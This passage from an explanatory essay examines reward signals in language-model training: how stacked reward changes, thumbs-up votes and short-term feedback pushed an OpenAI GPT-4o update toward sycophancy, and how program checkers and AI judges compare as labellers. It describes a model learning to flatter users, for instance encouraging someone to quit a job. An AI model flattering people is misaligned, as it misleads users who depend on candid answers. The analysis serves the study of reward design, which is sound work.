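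Changes to the reward that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose the main reward puts a candid reply 0.3 ahead of a flattering one, and two changes each add 0.2 to the flattering reply's reward. The candid reply still leads by 0.1 with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 0.1 and training pushes the model towards flattery. A developer who tests each change separately would miss this.

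A thumbs-up is a rating with two grades, but it differs from a paid rater's rating, so the episode may not be evidence against ratings in general. Users judge replies to their own questions, often about themselves, and they choose whether to vote. Suppose a candid reply helps 80% of users and a flattering one helps 70%. Of the users who are helped, 2% press thumbs-up for the candid reply and 4% for the flattering one. Of those who are not helped, 5% press thumbs-down in both cases. The candid reply then gets 62% approval among voters and the flattering one 65%, and collecting more votes would not correct the ranking.

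This breaks the first condition of Ji and colleagues' model, that a better reply gets a higher average rating. Comparisons would not necessarily have helped, because sycophancy is a bias in what people like, and a user who enjoys flattery may also prefer the flattering reply when shown both.

The checks before release support this reading. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account in a deeplearning.ai newsletter, reports that some testers found the model slightly off but that OpenAI launched it because of good results in A/B tests. In these tests, the developer gives different groups of users different versions and compares their reactions, which here favoured the version that OpenAI soon withdrew.

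The timing of feedback was also part of the problem. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a contextual bandit, the reward arrives right after the reply. If encouragement to quit a job pleases a user today and harms them next month, neither a rating nor a comparison made today will reflect the harm.

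According to the same post, OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in training its models, so the signal alone can't explain the failure. The episode shows that approval votes can reward the wrong thing when they carry too much weight. But because OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy the votes caused. It also doesn't show that comparisons by the same users would have done better.

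### Answers that a program can check

Developers now combine several kinds of signal. OpenAI wrote in its second post on the update that it was "always experimenting with new signals", each with its own quirks, according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. HelpSteer2's annotators scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, which turns a written standard into several ratings. For its language model Command A, Cohere had annotators score each of two replies from 1 to 5 and then state a preference, according to *Command A* (2025), though the paper describes this as a way to evaluate models.

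Zhao and colleagues credit the largest gains in reasoning, tool use and work as an agent to feedback from a program, rather than human opinion. The program checks the model's answers to coding or mathematics problems. In the theory, each check is a rating of 0 or 1 that means the same thing for every message. There are no differences between raters to correct, and the ratings are unbiased if the checker works.

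The advantage of a checker is clearest for strategies that comparisons undervalue. In the earlier example, backtracking was right 80% of the time and answering directly 60%, yet backtracking won only 47% of comparisons. No number of such comparisons would show that backtracking is better. With a checker, 27 answers from each strategy are enough to pick the better one with about 95% probability.

People still have to judge quality in tasks where nobody can write an automatic checker, such as research reports, trip planning and creative writing, which Zhao and colleagues name as examples. Even where a checker exists, it may measure only part of what matters. A program can confirm that code passes its tests but miss that the explanation is confusing. Developers who want both working code and a clear explanation have to combine the test results with human judgments, and comparisons alone don't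 determine how much weight to give each.

### When the labeller is a model

AI judges now do much of the labelling that people used to do. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared one with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese on about 100 pairs of replies per language. When neither called a tie, the judge and the person chose the same reply 88% to 93% of the time, but leaving out ties removes many of the hardest pairs. With ties included, Cohen's kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66. Each language had only one annotator, so these figures don't show how closely two people would have agreed.

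The bounds on sample size matter less when labels are this cheap. A developer can buy a million judgements, which almost eliminates the part of the error that shrinks like 1/√n but leaves the error caused by differences between the judge's preferences and people's. The theorems still apply if we read r as the reward that the judge's choices express, but they then guarantee only that the policy does well by that reward.

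The assumption that labels are independent is a bigger problem. Landesberg set GPT-5's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers, so asking the same question 100 times gives little more information than asking once. A mistake about one reply is also likely to recur on similar replies, so collecting more labels may not average it out. The size of a reward gap is harder to recover too, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates it from how often raters disagree, and a judge that always gives the same answer produces no disagreement. The results on error-free comparisons are the relevant ones for such a judge, including the proof that order alone can't identify the best policy when one policy must serve many messages.

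A model judge can report its uncertainty directly, which few human raters do well. When Landesberg asked the judge for the probability that one response was better, the stated probabilities were closer to the actual success rates than the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers, with an average error of 0.12 instead of 0.27. If the link function is known, one well-calibrated probability is enough to calculate the reward gap between two responses, but it doesn't show whether the judge is assessing the right qualities.

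Using a single judge removes one of the main arguments for comparisons, which is that different raters use the scale differently. The scores still contain offsets between prompts. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, and the correlation with the reference fell from 0.47 overall to 0.27 for differences between replies to the same prompt. Comparing two replies to the same prompt removes these offsets, but so does subtracting one reply's score from the other's.

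The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice between scores and comparisons. Landesberg had five models score replies one at a time on the same 500 prompts. Selecting replies by Llama-3.3-70B's scores gained 19% of the possible improvement, while selecting by GPT-5.2's gained 69%. That difference is larger than the gain from switching GPT-5 from scores to comparisons, although the two tests used different prompts and different numbers of candidates.
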